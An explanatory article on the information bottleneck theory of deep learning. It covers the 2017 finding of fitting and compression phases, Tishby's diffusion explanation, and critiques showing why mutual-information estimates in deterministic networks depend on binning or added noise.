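# The information bottleneck controversy and its lessons for measuring synergy and emergence in neural networks

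## Mutual information, the information bottleneck and the information plane

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning is a proposed explanation of why neural networks trained on a limited set of examples also do well on new ones. Naftali Tishby and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem developed it. Its central idea is that a good network discards input information that is irrelevant to the answer, and that information theory can measure how much it has discarded. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks first fit their labels and then compress their inputs. Other researchers soon disputed what they had measured. The dispute has outlasted the original claim, partly because researchers now use related quantities to look for synergy and emergence inside language models.

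### Networks, training and generalization

A feedforward neural network computes its output in stages, called *layers*. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers from the previous layer by a table of adjustable weights, W_k, adds a constant to each result and applies a fixed function σ, the *activation function*, to each sum. The outputs of layer k, called its *activations*, are h_k = σ(W_k h_{k−1} + b_k), where b_k is the list of constants.

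Two choices of σ come up repeatedly in the dispute. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number into the range between −1 and 1 and flattens towards both ends, so inputs of 1, 2 and 3 give about 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995. The rectified linear unit, ReLU, outputs zero for every negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A function *saturates* where it flattens, so tanh saturates on both sides and ReLU only on the negative side.

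Training adjusts the network's weights, usually by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). Each step of SGD draws a small random batch of labelled examples and makes the small change to the weights that would reduce the error on that batch fastest. The steps repeat over many passes through the data (*epochs*). Because each batch is a random sample, each step is a noisy version of the one that would be computed from the full training set.

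A network could reach low error on its training set by memorizing the examples, so low training error is not the real aim. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) defines the *generalization error* as the expected difference between a network's average error over all the examples it might encounter and its average error over the examples it learned from. A network *generalizes* when that difference is small. Nobody had a comprehensive explanation of why deep networks generalize as well as they do, and Tishby and his colleagues hoped to provide one.

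### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose that X is a whole number from 0 to 7, each equally likely. Three yes-or-no questions always pin it down, and no scheme of questions does better on average. The *entropy* of X is therefore 3 bits. The general formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), and Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, reads it in just this way, as roughly the minimal number of binary questions needed to determine X. (The 2017 paper prints his name as Schwartz-Ziv.)

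Now give each number a label Y, "high" for 4 to 7 and "low" for 0 to 3. The label alone has an entropy of 1 bit. *Mutual information* is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Learning that the label is "high" leaves four candidates for X, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so I(X;Y) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The other direction gives the same answer, because knowing X removes all 1 bit of uncertainty about Y. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, so unlike correlation, it detects any form of dependence.

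The theory relies mainly on two properties of mutual information. One is *invariance under invertible transformations*. Replacing the eight numbers with eight colours, one per number, leaves every value above unchanged, because each colour can be translated back to its number. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used this property to treat a whole layer as one variable, regardless of what any single neuron encodes.

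Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also acknowledged that the invariance has a serious drawback. Suppose that the "high" label went to 0, 3, 5 and 6 instead of 4, 5, 6 and 7. The "high" inputs would then be scattered across the range instead of grouped at one end, but I(X;Y) would still be 1 bit. Mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from a nearly random one, since it ignores which inputs are close to each other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed adding a little noise to the rule, so that inputs near the boundary get an uncertain label and the probabilities reflect where the boundary lies.

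The other property is the *data processing inequality*. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Processing Y can lose information about X but cannot add any. In a feedforward network, each layer depends only on the layer before it, so no layer can carry more information about the input than an earlier layer does.

### The bottleneck

Let T be some summary of X. Statisticians call T *sufficient* for Y if it carries everything that X has to tell about Y, that is, if I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). Keeping X whole is trivially sufficient. A *minimal* sufficient statistic is the coarsest summary that still qualifies. Here are some summaries of the number from 0 to 7, in bits:

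| What T keeps of X | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | 1 |
| The pair (0–1, 2–3, 4–5 or 6–7) | 2 | 1 |
| The half (0–3 or 4–7) | 1 | 1 |
| Odd or even | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the half is the minimal sufficient statistic. Odd-or-even takes up just as many bits and is useless for the label.

Real data are rarely this simple. If each number had a slightly different probability of "high", no two numbers could share a summary without some loss, and the only sufficient statistic would be as detailed as X itself. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby make the stronger claim that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for very special distributions. A useful theory therefore has to allow some loss of information.

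Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, had supplied the relaxed version long before anyone applied it to deep networks. Their example was speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, and still preserves the words. But if the task is to recognize the speaker, then the speaker's identity is the relevant variable and a transcript may be a poor summary. The standard theory of lossy compression, rate distortion theory, needs someone to specify in advance how bad each kind of error is, and for speech nobody knows how to do that. Tishby and colleagues let a second variable Y settle what counts as relevant. Their method looks for the encoder p(t|x), a possibly random rule for assigning summaries to inputs, that minimizes

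I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term counts the bits that the summary keeps about the input, and the second rewards bits about the label. The objective favours keeping up to β extra bits about the input for each extra bit about the label. At β = 0, every input gets the same summary. As β grows without limit, the solution moves towards arbitrarily fine detail.

In the table, keeping nothing scores 0, keeping the half scores 1 − β, and the finer summaries score 2 − β and 3 − β. So below β = 1 it is best to keep nothing, and above it to keep the half. The jump is abrupt because the label here follows from the input with certainty. When labels are noisy, the best achievable trade-offs form a smoothly bending curve with slope 1/β, and each β picks out one point on it. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby restricted their analysis to that case. (Some later work attaches β to the compression term instead, as in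 a method that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe, and there a large β means more compression.)

The optimal encoder has a form that helps to show what the method does:

p(t|x) = p(t) / Z(x,β) · exp(−β D_KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. An input is likely to go to the summary whose label probabilities resemble its own, so two very different inputs go to the same summary if they predict the same labels. The right-hand side also depends on the encoder, so the solution has to be found iteratively. Tishby and colleagues assumed that the joint distribution of X and Y was known. To simplify the exposition, they also assumed that X and T were finite sets, noting that "a continuous space should first be quantized". The finite-set assumption was harmless in 1999 but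 became contentious once T was a layer of real-valued activations.

### Layers as points on a plane

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, carried the idea over to deep networks. They observed that the label, the input, the successive layers T₁, T₂ and so on, and finally the network's prediction form a chain in which each member depends only on the one before. The data processing inequality then gives two orderings:

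H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

Every layer is thus a candidate bottleneck, and one can ask how close each comes to the best trade-off. In the ideal network, the first sequence falls steeply while the second hardly falls at all.

Tishby and Zaslavsky used an earlier finite-sample bound to argue that a steep fall in I(X;T) helps generalization. A summary may seem more informative about the label in n training examples than it really is. The bound limits this excess to the order of K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of labels and K is the number of distinct values the summary takes, effectively 2 to the power I(X;T). Each extra bit about the input therefore doubles the possible excess, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples. The bound doesn't support their stronger conclusion that compression is necessary for generalization, because a worst-case bound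 can guarantee that a compressed summary will do tolerably well without showing that an uncompressed one will do badly.

They also proposed plotting the layers on an *information plane*. Their figure, drawn in the style of a rate-distortion curve, sketched a hypothetical path and included no measurements from a network. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the axes that are now standard, with I(X;T) on the horizontal and I(T;Y) on the vertical.

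For the number from 0 to 7, the plane is a box 3 bits wide and 1 bit high, with the raw input in the top right corner. The boundary of what is achievable rises diagonally from the bottom left corner to the top edge at 1 bit across, then runs flat to the right. Keeping only the half gives the point at that bend, and keeping only odd-or-even gives the point directly below it on the bottom edge. The layers of a network, in order, trace a path that starts towards the right and can only go left or down. A good path moves left along the top edge and stops near the bend.

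Plotting a layer's two coordinates after every epoch traces its path during training. Upward movement means the layer is gaining information about the labels, and leftward movement means it is losing information about the input. In the 2017 result, the path rose quickly and then took a long drift to the left.

### Quantity, assumption and estimator

Placing a real layer on the plane requires a value for I(X;T). The joint distribution of inputs and activations determines this value, even if no one can compute it. Whether it is finite, and whether training can change it, depends on assumptions about that distribution, such as whether the inputs form a finite list or a continuum, and whether the network adds random noise to its activations. In a deterministic network, which always gives the same activations for the same input, I(X;T) is typically either infinite or a constant that training cannot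 change.

An *estimator* calculates an estimate of mutual information from a sample of activations. The simplest method is *binning*, which divides the range of each neuron's output into intervals, replaces each activation with the interval it falls in, and counts the occurrences. Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), handled continuous signals by dividing them into small regions and letting the regions shrink. A binned estimate instead uses one fixed width, so it can be far from the limit that Shannon's method approaches.

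*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates this with an invented layer, 512 data points and four equally likely classes, so the label has 2 bits of entropy. If one bin is wide enough to contain all the classes, the estimates of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are both close to zero. If each class forms a tight cluster in its own bin, both estimates are 2 bits. With very fine bins, nearly every point has its own bin, and the estimate of I(X;T) approaches 9 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 512. The estimate can move across this range without any change to the network.

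Binned estimates also lack two properties that made mutual information attractive, invariance under invertible transformations and the guarantee of the data processing inequality. Dividing every activation by ten is invertible, so it leaves I(X;T) unchanged, but with fixed bins it has the same effect on the estimate as making the bins ten times wider. The data processing inequality can also fail. Geiger recounts an experiment by Schiemer and Ye on a network whose third hidden layer had 2 neurons and whose fourth had 12. The binned estimate of information about the input was higher in the fourth layer than in the third throughout training, which is impossible for the true mutual information. The estimate was higher because twelve neurons offer more combinations of bins for the inputs to spread across. Geiger advises against directly comparing information planes that come from different estimators,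 even if their axes have the same labels.

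## The 2017 experiment that reported a fitting phase and a compression phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby needed a task in which they knew the probability of every input and every label to follow real layers across the information plane. Nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from, so they invented a problem small enough to enumerate. They trained networks on it from 50 random starting points and recorded each layer's position on the plane as training went on.

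### The task and the networks

Each input consists of 12 binary digits, which represent 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. All 2¹² = 4096 patterns are equally likely, so H(X) is 12 bits. The label depends only on features of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. The patterns form 64 groups, each made up of patterns that can be rotated into one another, and all the patterns in a group have the same label probabilities. The group is therefore a minimal sufficient statistic for the label. Identifying the group takes at most 6 bits, so a summary that keeps only the group discards at least half of the information in the input without losing any information about the label.

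The rule that generates the labels reduces each pattern x to a single rotation-invariant number ψ(x), compares it with a threshold θ, and turns the difference into a probability:

p(y=1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(ψ(x) − θ)))

The threshold makes the two labels about equally common, and γ controls how sharply the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby set γ high enough for I(X;Y) to be about 0.99 bits out of a possible 1. The missing 0.01 bits are due to label noise near the threshold. They had recommended this noise in a section on "the crucial role of noise", but the networks themselves are deterministic.

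The networks had up to seven fully connected hidden layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, though one caption in the paper lists the widths as 12-10-8-6-4-2-1. The hidden layers used tanh, and the output layer used a sigmoid, the same S-shaped function as in the label rule. SGD minimized the *cross-entropy loss*, a standard measure of error that is large when a network confidently predicts the wrong label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby added no explicit regularization, meaning no extra penalty pushing a network towards small weights or simple representations.

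### How they measured a layer

They binned every neuron's activation into 30 equal intervals from −1 to 1, each about 0.067 wide. The paper at one point calls the binned values "arctan" outputs, almost certainly a mistake for tanh, since arctan values can reach about ±1.57, outside the bins. The mistake remains in the 2018 revision of the paper that Shwartz-Ziv included in his thesis.

After binning, the state of a layer is a list of intervals, one per neuron. A given input always produces the same list, so the computed I(X;T) is the entropy of the lists. If all 4096 inputs produce different lists, the value is 12 bits. If each list is shared by two inputs, it is 11 bits. The two-neuron layer has only 30² = 900 possible lists, so its value cannot exceed about 9.8 bits. When the measured information about the input falls, more inputs share a list. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of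 Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) repeats later critics' correction that the plotted quantity is I(X;Bin(T)), the information in the binned activations, and not I(X;T).

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby computed the other coordinate, I(T;Y), over all 4096 patterns, including those a network had not seen in training, so it reflects how useful a layer is for new patterns as well as memorized ones. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times, each with new random starting weights and a new random choice of training patterns.

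### Fast fitting and slow compression

In the main runs, the networks trained on 85% of the patterns (about 3,480). At the start, with random weights, the early layers held most of the information about the label and the deep layers held little, as expected when each layer applies a random transformation that can only lose information.

Over the next few hundred epochs, I(T;Y) rose in every layer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the *empirical error minimization* phase, but it is now usually called the fitting phase. In the compression phase that followed, the layers' measured information about the input fell slowly over thousands of epochs, moving them left on the plane, while their information about the label stayed high or continued to rise. Fitting took up roughly the first 4% of a 9,000-epoch run, so the paper's headline result was that networks spend most of their training compressing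 the input, not fitting the labels.

The fitting phase was expected, because reducing the cross-entropy loss roughly amounts to raising the label information. The compression phase needed an explanation, because nothing in the training procedure explicitly rewarded a network for discarding information about the input. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended at nearby points despite starting from different weights. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby took this similarity as justification for averaging the paths.

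They then varied the amount of training data, using 5%, 45% and 85% of the patterns. With 5%, about 205 patterns, the fitting phase looked much the same, but during compression the layers lost information about the label as well as the input. With 85%, label information mostly rose during compression. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby interpreted the loss of label information in the small sample as overfitting, in which a network adapts to chance features of its training examples, and noted that stopping training early would avoid it. They attributed the overfitting largely to compression itself, which simplified the representation and discarded relevant details along with irrelevant ones. On their account, then, compression can help generalization only if the training sample is large enough to indicate which details are safe to lose.

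In runs on between 3% and 85% of the patterns, each layer's final positions lay along a smooth line that climbed as the sample grew. The early layers barely moved, since even random weights preserve most of the information there. The middle layers ended up with *more* information about the input with more training data, because the larger sample made more of the input's details useful for predicting the label.

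### The change in the gradients

To find out what triggered the compression phase, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked at the gradients, which determine how far and in which direction SGD changes each weight. Gradients vary from batch to batch. Suppose that for one weight the gradient is 9, 10, 10 and 11 on four successive batches. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the weight moves steadily in one direction. If the values are instead −3, 4, −2 and 1, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is about 2.7, so the weight moves back and forth with no net change. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is the gradient's *signal-to-noise ratio*. They computed it for each layer from the overall size of the means and the overall size of the standard deviations across all the layer's weights.

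The ratio was high early in training and then dropped sharply at around epoch 350. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the period before the drop the *drift* phase and the period after it the *diffusion* phase. Such a drop is generally expected once the training error has become small, because the gradients from different batches then have little direction in common. The timing interested them because compression began at about the same point.

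Shwartz-Ziv reports a further check in the 2018 revision. Changing the batch size changes both when the ratio drops and when compression starts, and the two times followed a linear trend across batch sizes. This trend would appear if noisy gradients caused compression, but also if the drop and compression each resulted separately from the training error becoming small.

### The diffusion argument

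Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had a physical explanation of why noise in the gradients should make layers forget their inputs. It runs as follows:

1. Once the training error is small, the gradient from each batch is mostly noise.
2. The weights then move almost at random, like a particle diffusing in a liquid, as long as the training error stays small.
3. Random motion of this kind settles into the most spread-out distribution of weights, the one with the highest entropy, that is compatible with the small error. (The Fokker–Planck equation, which physicists use to describe how the probabilities of a diffusing quantity change over time, has this distribution as its stationary solution.)
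4. Maximizing the entropy of the weights also maximizes H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains when the state of a layer is known.
5. H(X) is fixed, and I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), so the information about the input falls to the lowest value that the error constraint allows.

Premises 1 to 3 concern the weights, and premise 4 extends the argument to the inputs. Other researchers later tested whether gradient noise is needed. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, for example, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset at every step.

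If the argument is right, the final weights are largely random, and many different networks should perform equally well. Consistent with this, the weights leading into different neurons of the same layer showed very little correlation at the end of training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that interpreting single weights or single neurons in such networks is meaningless. They also thought that SGD used more computation than necessary to generate random motion, and suggested that simpler random-search algorithms could replace it after the fitting phase.

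They also used diffusion to explain why depth helps. For simple diffusion, the time needed to compress a layer grows exponentially with the amount of compression relative to the previous layer, so many small compressions are much quicker than one large one. For example, if removing n bits took 2ⁿ units of time, removing 6 bits in a single layer would take 64 units, while removing 3 bits in each of two layers would take 8 + 8 = 16, even if the layers were compressed one after the other.

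Networks with more hidden layers trained faster. In the revised paper, the number of iterations needed to reach 98% accuracy fell by a factor of roughly k^1.8 for k layers, and networks with four hidden layers took about twice as long as those with five or six. The early layers moved first during fitting, but the layers nearest the output moved first during compression.

### How close the layers came to the bottleneck curve

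Under the 2015 proposal, good layers should approach the best possible trade-off between compression and prediction. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a problem small enough that they could compute the optimal curve and see how far the layers were from it.

They inserted each trained layer's decoder, p(y|t), which gives the label probabilities for each binned state, into the formula for the optimal encoder. This produced an ideal encoder for every value of β. For each layer, they chose the β whose ideal encoder was closest to the layer's actual encoder, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The layers lay very close to the theoretical curve, and the curve's slope at each layer's position agreed with their estimate of 1/β for that layer. β decreased with depth, so deeper layers corresponded to trade-offs that favoured compression more strongly.

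The match between encoders is partly a test of self-consistency, because the ideal encoder is computed from the layer's own decoder. The formula holds at every stationary point of the bottleneck objective, which may not be the best solution. The layers' closeness to the curve is separate evidence, but both comparisons use the binned activations, so any distortion from binning affects both.

### Three claims

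Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, later broke the theory down into three claims:

- Training has two phases, fitting and then compression.
- Compression happens because the noise in SGD makes the weights diffuse.
- Compression is a cause of the good generalization of deep networks.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. Layers might compress for a reason other than gradient noise, such as the shape of the activation function. Compression might also have no effect on how well the network handles new examples.

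The 2017 experiment supports these claims to different degrees. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed the two phases directly, at least in the binned quantity they plotted. Their support for the role of noise was the coincidence in timing and the diffusion argument. For generalization, they showed that label information, measured over all patterns, was high by the end of compression when the training set was large. They did not compare networks that compressed with otherwise similar networks that did not, which is the comparison most needed to support a causal claim.

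Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby were inconsistent about how much they had established. The abstract of their 2017 paper describes a "generalization through noise mechanism" as unique to deep networks, but the paper also acknowledges that the findings should be verified on larger problems. Its networks are tiny by practical standards. They did test some rules without the rotational symmetry, which they put in the supplementary material. They did not know what determines where the layers end up, but suspected that different layers experience different levels of gradient noise and therefore settle in different places.

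The revised manuscript in Shwartz-Ziv's 2021 thesis, listed there as unpublished, is a little more guarded. It describes the layers as "on or relatively close to" the optimal bound for large enough training samples, while the 2017 abstract described them as on the bound or very close to it. Shwartz-Ziv and his supervisor write only that they suspect compression helps to avoid overfitting.

### Reception

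The paper went online in March 2017, and Tishby presented the results widely that year. At Berkeley in June, his *A Deeper Understating of Deep Learning* (2017) listed the two phases, in general terms, among the new insights about deep networks. A video of a talk he gave in Berlin spread among AI researchers over the summer, and in September Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) brought the story to a much wider audience.

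Tishby said that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had emailed him after watching the Berlin talk. Hinton called it extremely interesting and said that it was very rare to hear a really original idea that might solve a major puzzle, although he would need to listen to the talk another 10,000 times to really understand it. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist at New York University, told the magazine that as a general principle of learning, the idea "somehow smells right". Alex Alemi of Google Research, who was already building approximate bottleneck methods for large networks, thought it could help explain existing networks and design new training objectives.

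The article also included doubts. Brenden Lake, who studies human and machine learning at New York University, said that children can learn a handwritten character from a single example, without anything like a long compression phase. Andrew Saxe, then at Harvard, said that some very large networks seem to generalize well without drawn-out compression, and that researchers often stop training early to prevent overfitting. Tishby replied that the networks Saxe had analysed differed from standard architectures, and that the bottleneck bound still explained their generalization better than other methods did.

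Quanta Magazine also described newer experiments that were not in the paper. It said the original network had 282 connections, which fits the layer widths in the paper's caption but not those in its main text. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had now trained networks with 330,000 connections on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They reported the same two phases, with an even sharper transition, and the same convergence to the theoretical bound. Tishby said he was now completely convinced that the phenomenon was general. The paper had called for this kind of larger test, but readers of the article could not check how he and his student had estimated mutual information in a network of that size, where enumerating every possible input is infeasible.

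On 15 November 2017, a computer science blogger reviewing Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that the paper fully justified the excitement around it. Nine days later, the same blog covered *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2017), a then-anonymous conference submission by Saxe and colleagues, and described it as an important update on the limitations of the approach.

Tishby's claims grew larger. In a lecture at the Technion in Haifa that same month, Tishby (2017) announced a "novel comprehensive theory" of large-scale learning with deep networks. He promised to prove a new generalization bound in which compressing the input matters far more than the size of the family of functions a network can represent. At the American Physical Society's meeting in March 2018, Tishby's *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks* called deep networks "provably optimal universal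 learning machines" and credited noisy gradients with making them so.

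## Why mutual information is infinite or constant in a deterministic network

The 2017 information planes show I(X;T) rising and then falling during training. In a tanh network that computes with exact arithmetic, the true I(X;T) is infinite if the inputs come from a continuous range, and almost always equals the entropy of the inputs if they come from a finite list, so it does not rise or fall during training. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al.) notes that this problem was already well known, citing a 1981 paper by Laughlin and Tishby and Zaslavsky's own 2015 proposal.

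### Continuous inputs

Suppose X can be any real number between 0 and 1, and a single neuron computes T = tanh(X). Because tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs, knowing T exactly is enough to work out X exactly. One bit specifies which half of the range X lies in, a second specifies which quarter, and so on without end. T determines all of these bits, so it carries infinitely many bits about X.

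The entropy formula gives the same result. For a continuous variable with density p, entropy becomes H(T) = −∫ p(t) log₂ p(t) dt, which can be negative. A variable spread evenly over an interval of width a has an entropy of log₂ a, which is 0 bits for a width of 1, −1 bit for a width of ½ and about −10 bits for a width of 0.001. As the interval shrinks to a point, the entropy goes to minus infinity. Once X is known, T can only be at one point, so H(T|X) = −∞. As long as H(T) is finite,

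I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = ∞

This derivation assumes that the activations have a density, which many layers lack. Two neurons that receive the same single input, for example, trace a curve in the plane, and a curve has no area over which to spread a density. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved a more general theorem with two conditions:

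- Part of the input distribution has a density that is continuous on some closed and bounded region. Roughly, some of the probability is spread smoothly over a volume, not concentrated on isolated points or thin surfaces.
- The activation function either has a continuous and strictly positive derivative or is *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that it never stretches or shrinks the distance between two inputs by more than a fixed factor.

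Under these conditions, I(X;T) is infinite in every hidden layer for almost every choice of weights. The exceptions, such as setting all the weights to zero, have zero volume in the space of possible weights. Tanh and the sigmoid meet the condition on the activation function because their derivatives are strictly positive, and leaky ReLU, which has a small slope on the negative side, meets it because it is bi-Lipschitz. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain, the proof shows that the *correlation dimension*, a measure of how probability spreads out at very small scales, stays positive from layer to layer.

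I(X;T) can be infinite even when a layer discards part of its input. If the input consists of two independent continuous variables, I(X;T) is infinite whether the layer copies both or copies one and ignores the other.

The theorem does not cover plain ReLU, for which I(X;T) can be finite or infinite depending on the weights. In one of Amjad and Geiger's examples, the inputs lie in separate intervals with gaps between them, and the network subtracts one ReLU neuron from another. As the input increases, the output stays at zero, rises linearly and then stays constant. If the rise falls inside a gap, every input produces one of two output values, so I(X;T) is at most 1 bit. A small change to the weights can move the rise into one of the intervals, which makes I(X;T) infinite.

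Estimators of mutual information are valid only when the true value is finite. Amjad and Geiger concluded that when it is infinite, an estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the true mutual information.

### A finite list of inputs

The 2017 task avoids the infinity because it has only 4096 possible inputs, all equally likely. The exact value for a layer follows in three steps:

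1. The network is deterministic, so H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(T).
2. If every pattern produces its own activations, T takes 4096 equally likely values.
3. H(T) is therefore log₂ 4096 = 12 bits.

This calculation uses neither the weights nor the number of neurons. Even the two-neuron layer carries 12 bits, because two real numbers can distinguish 4096 patterns, however small the gaps between them. The information about the label is also constant, since a layer that distinguishes every pattern has I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), or about 0.99 bits in this task. An exact information plane would show every tanh layer at the same point, (12, 0.99), at every epoch.

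Two input patterns produce the same activations in a tanh layer only if they give every neuron the same weighted sum. For any given pair, the weights that do this have zero volume in the space of possible weights. The 4096 patterns form about 8.4 million pairs, and the union of that many zero-volume sets also has zero volume. Random starting weights therefore give every pattern different activations with probability one. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, extend the argument to networks after a fixed number of training steps.

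Merging one pair of patterns lowers H(T) by only 2/4096 of a bit, or about 0.0005 bits. ReLU layers can lose information in this way, because any two patterns that leave all the neurons in a layer at zero become identical. But I(X;T) then changes only in steps, when inputs merge or separate, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This was a serious obstacle for Amjad and Geiger, who were mainly interested in training networks to minimize the bottleneck objective, because gradient descent needs a nonzero gradient to update the weights.

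The same calculation applies to any dataset whose examples all produce different activations. For the 60,000 training images in MNIST, I(X;T) is log₂ 60,000, or about 15.9 bits. Doubling the number of distinct images would add exactly one bit, whatever the network had learned. As the dataset grows, I(X;T) increases without limit, towards the infinite value for continuous inputs.

### When the label is a function of the input

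The bottleneck curve poses a separate problem, even when I(X;T) is finite and easy to compute. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, analysed tasks in which each input has exactly one correct label, so that Y = f(X). They think most real classification problems are like this. Any training set without repeated inputs has this property.

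A summary T cannot carry more information about the label Y than it carries about the input X, or more than H(Y). When Y = f(X), the best summaries reach the lower of these two limits, so the curve has the same shape as in the example of the number from 0 to 7, with its corner where both coordinates equal H(Y).

The abrupt jump at β = 1 in that example is general too. For any T and any β above 1,

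I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) H(Y)

A copy of the label, T = Y, reaches this lower bound, so it is optimal for every β above 1. At β = 1, every point on the diagonal is equally optimal. (Kolchinsky and colleagues multiply the compression term by β, so their range from 0 to 1 corresponds to values above 1 here.) With noiseless labels the curve has only two slopes, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's comparison of each layer's β with the slope at its position would have little meaning.

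A representation on the curve is also not necessarily useful. Consider a summary that gives the correct label with probability α and a blank otherwise. For the number from 0 to 7 and α = ½, it carries half a bit about the number and half a bit about the label, so it lies on the diagonal. It compresses the input by discarding it half the time, without grouping similar inputs together. Every point on the diagonal has a solution of this kind, and the bottleneck objective has the same value for it as for a more interesting summary with the same two coordinates.

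If a network classifies every input correctly, its last hidden layer must carry all H(Y) bits of information about the label. Earlier layers carry at least as much, by the data processing inequality, and no layer can carry more than H(Y). All the layers therefore have the same label information and can differ only in how much they retain about the input. In the 2017 account, by contrast, deeper layers lose some label information in exchange for more compression. Kolchinsky and colleagues stress that their argument neither proves nor disproves that SGD favours compressed representations.

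They demonstrated the effects on MNIST, using a network with a noisy two-neuron bottleneck, where Gaussian noise kept I(X;T) finite. With the standard objective, varying β produced only three kinds of solution. One kept about 8 nats (11.5 bits) of information about the image, another gave each digit its own tight cluster, and the third kept no information. Replacing I(X;T) with its square produced intermediate solutions, but the groupings were arbitrary. In one solution, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared a third. Other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently.

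These results do not apply exactly to the 2017 task because its labels are noisy, but Kolchinsky and colleagues also proved approximate versions for labels that are nearly a function of the input. If the joint distribution of inputs and labels is within a distance ε of a noiseless one, layers can trade off label information only up to the order of −ε log ε. For ε = 0.01, −ε log ε is about 0.07 bits. Label noise in the 2017 task accounts for only about 0.01 bits, so the task is probably close enough to noiseless for the approximate results to matter.

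### Noise and bins that exist only in the analysis

To get a finite value that changes during training, researchers have to add something that the network does not contain. They can analyse T = h + Z, where h is the layer's activations and Z is random noise independent of the input. Then H(T|X) = H(Z), which is finite, and I(X;T) = H(T) − H(Z). Binning has a similar effect because it treats nearby activations as identical. In both cases, the network still passes the exact h to its next layer.

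Saxe and colleagues used a very small example to show what goes wrong. A linear network has one hidden neuron, h = w₁X, and the output w₂h. Now divide the first weight by c and multiply the second by c. The output is cw₂ · (w₁/c)X = w₂w₁X, exactly as before, so both networks make the same predictions on every input and generalize identically. If X has a standard normal distribution and the added noise has variance s², the formula in the paper gives

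I(T;X) = log(w₁²/c² + s²) − log(s²)

With w₁ = s = 1 and logarithms to base 2, this is log₂ 2 = 1 bit for c = 1, and log₂ 1.01 ≈ 0.014 bits for c = 10. The formula omits the factor of ½ from the entropy of a normal distribution, which the paper includes elsewhere, so the correct values are 0.5 and about 0.007 bits. With or without the factor, measured information falls about seventyfold while the network's behaviour stays the same.

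This number alone would suggest that the rescaled network has discarded nearly everything about its input, even though its second weight is ten times larger and its output therefore responds to differences in h that are ten times smaller. For the noise to be equivalent in both networks, its standard deviation would also have to be ten times smaller in the rescaled one, but a fixed noise level or bin width stays the same. The rescaling also works for ReLU layers if c is positive, but it is not exact for tanh because tanh(x/c) is not the same as tanh(x)/c.

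The data processing inequality fails for a related reason. Suppose the first layer is h₁ = X, the second is h₂ = 10h₁, and the analyst adds separate noise of variance 1 to each. The first layer then has ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits about the input, and the second has ½ log₂ 101 ≈ 3.3 bits, even though the second layer is computed only from the first. If the noise were part of the network, the second layer would receive h₁ + Z₁ and amplify the noise along with the signal. It would then have about 0.496 bits about the input, slightly less than the first layer, as the inequality requires.

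With noise added only for analysis, the noisy second layer T₂ depends on h₁ but not on the noisy first layer T₁. The inequality therefore guarantees only that I(X;h₁) ≥ I(X;T₂), which sets no upper limit on I(X;T₂) because I(X;h₁) is infinite. Binning only for analysis has the same effect, which is why the binned estimate could rise from one layer to the next in Schiemer and Ye's experiment.

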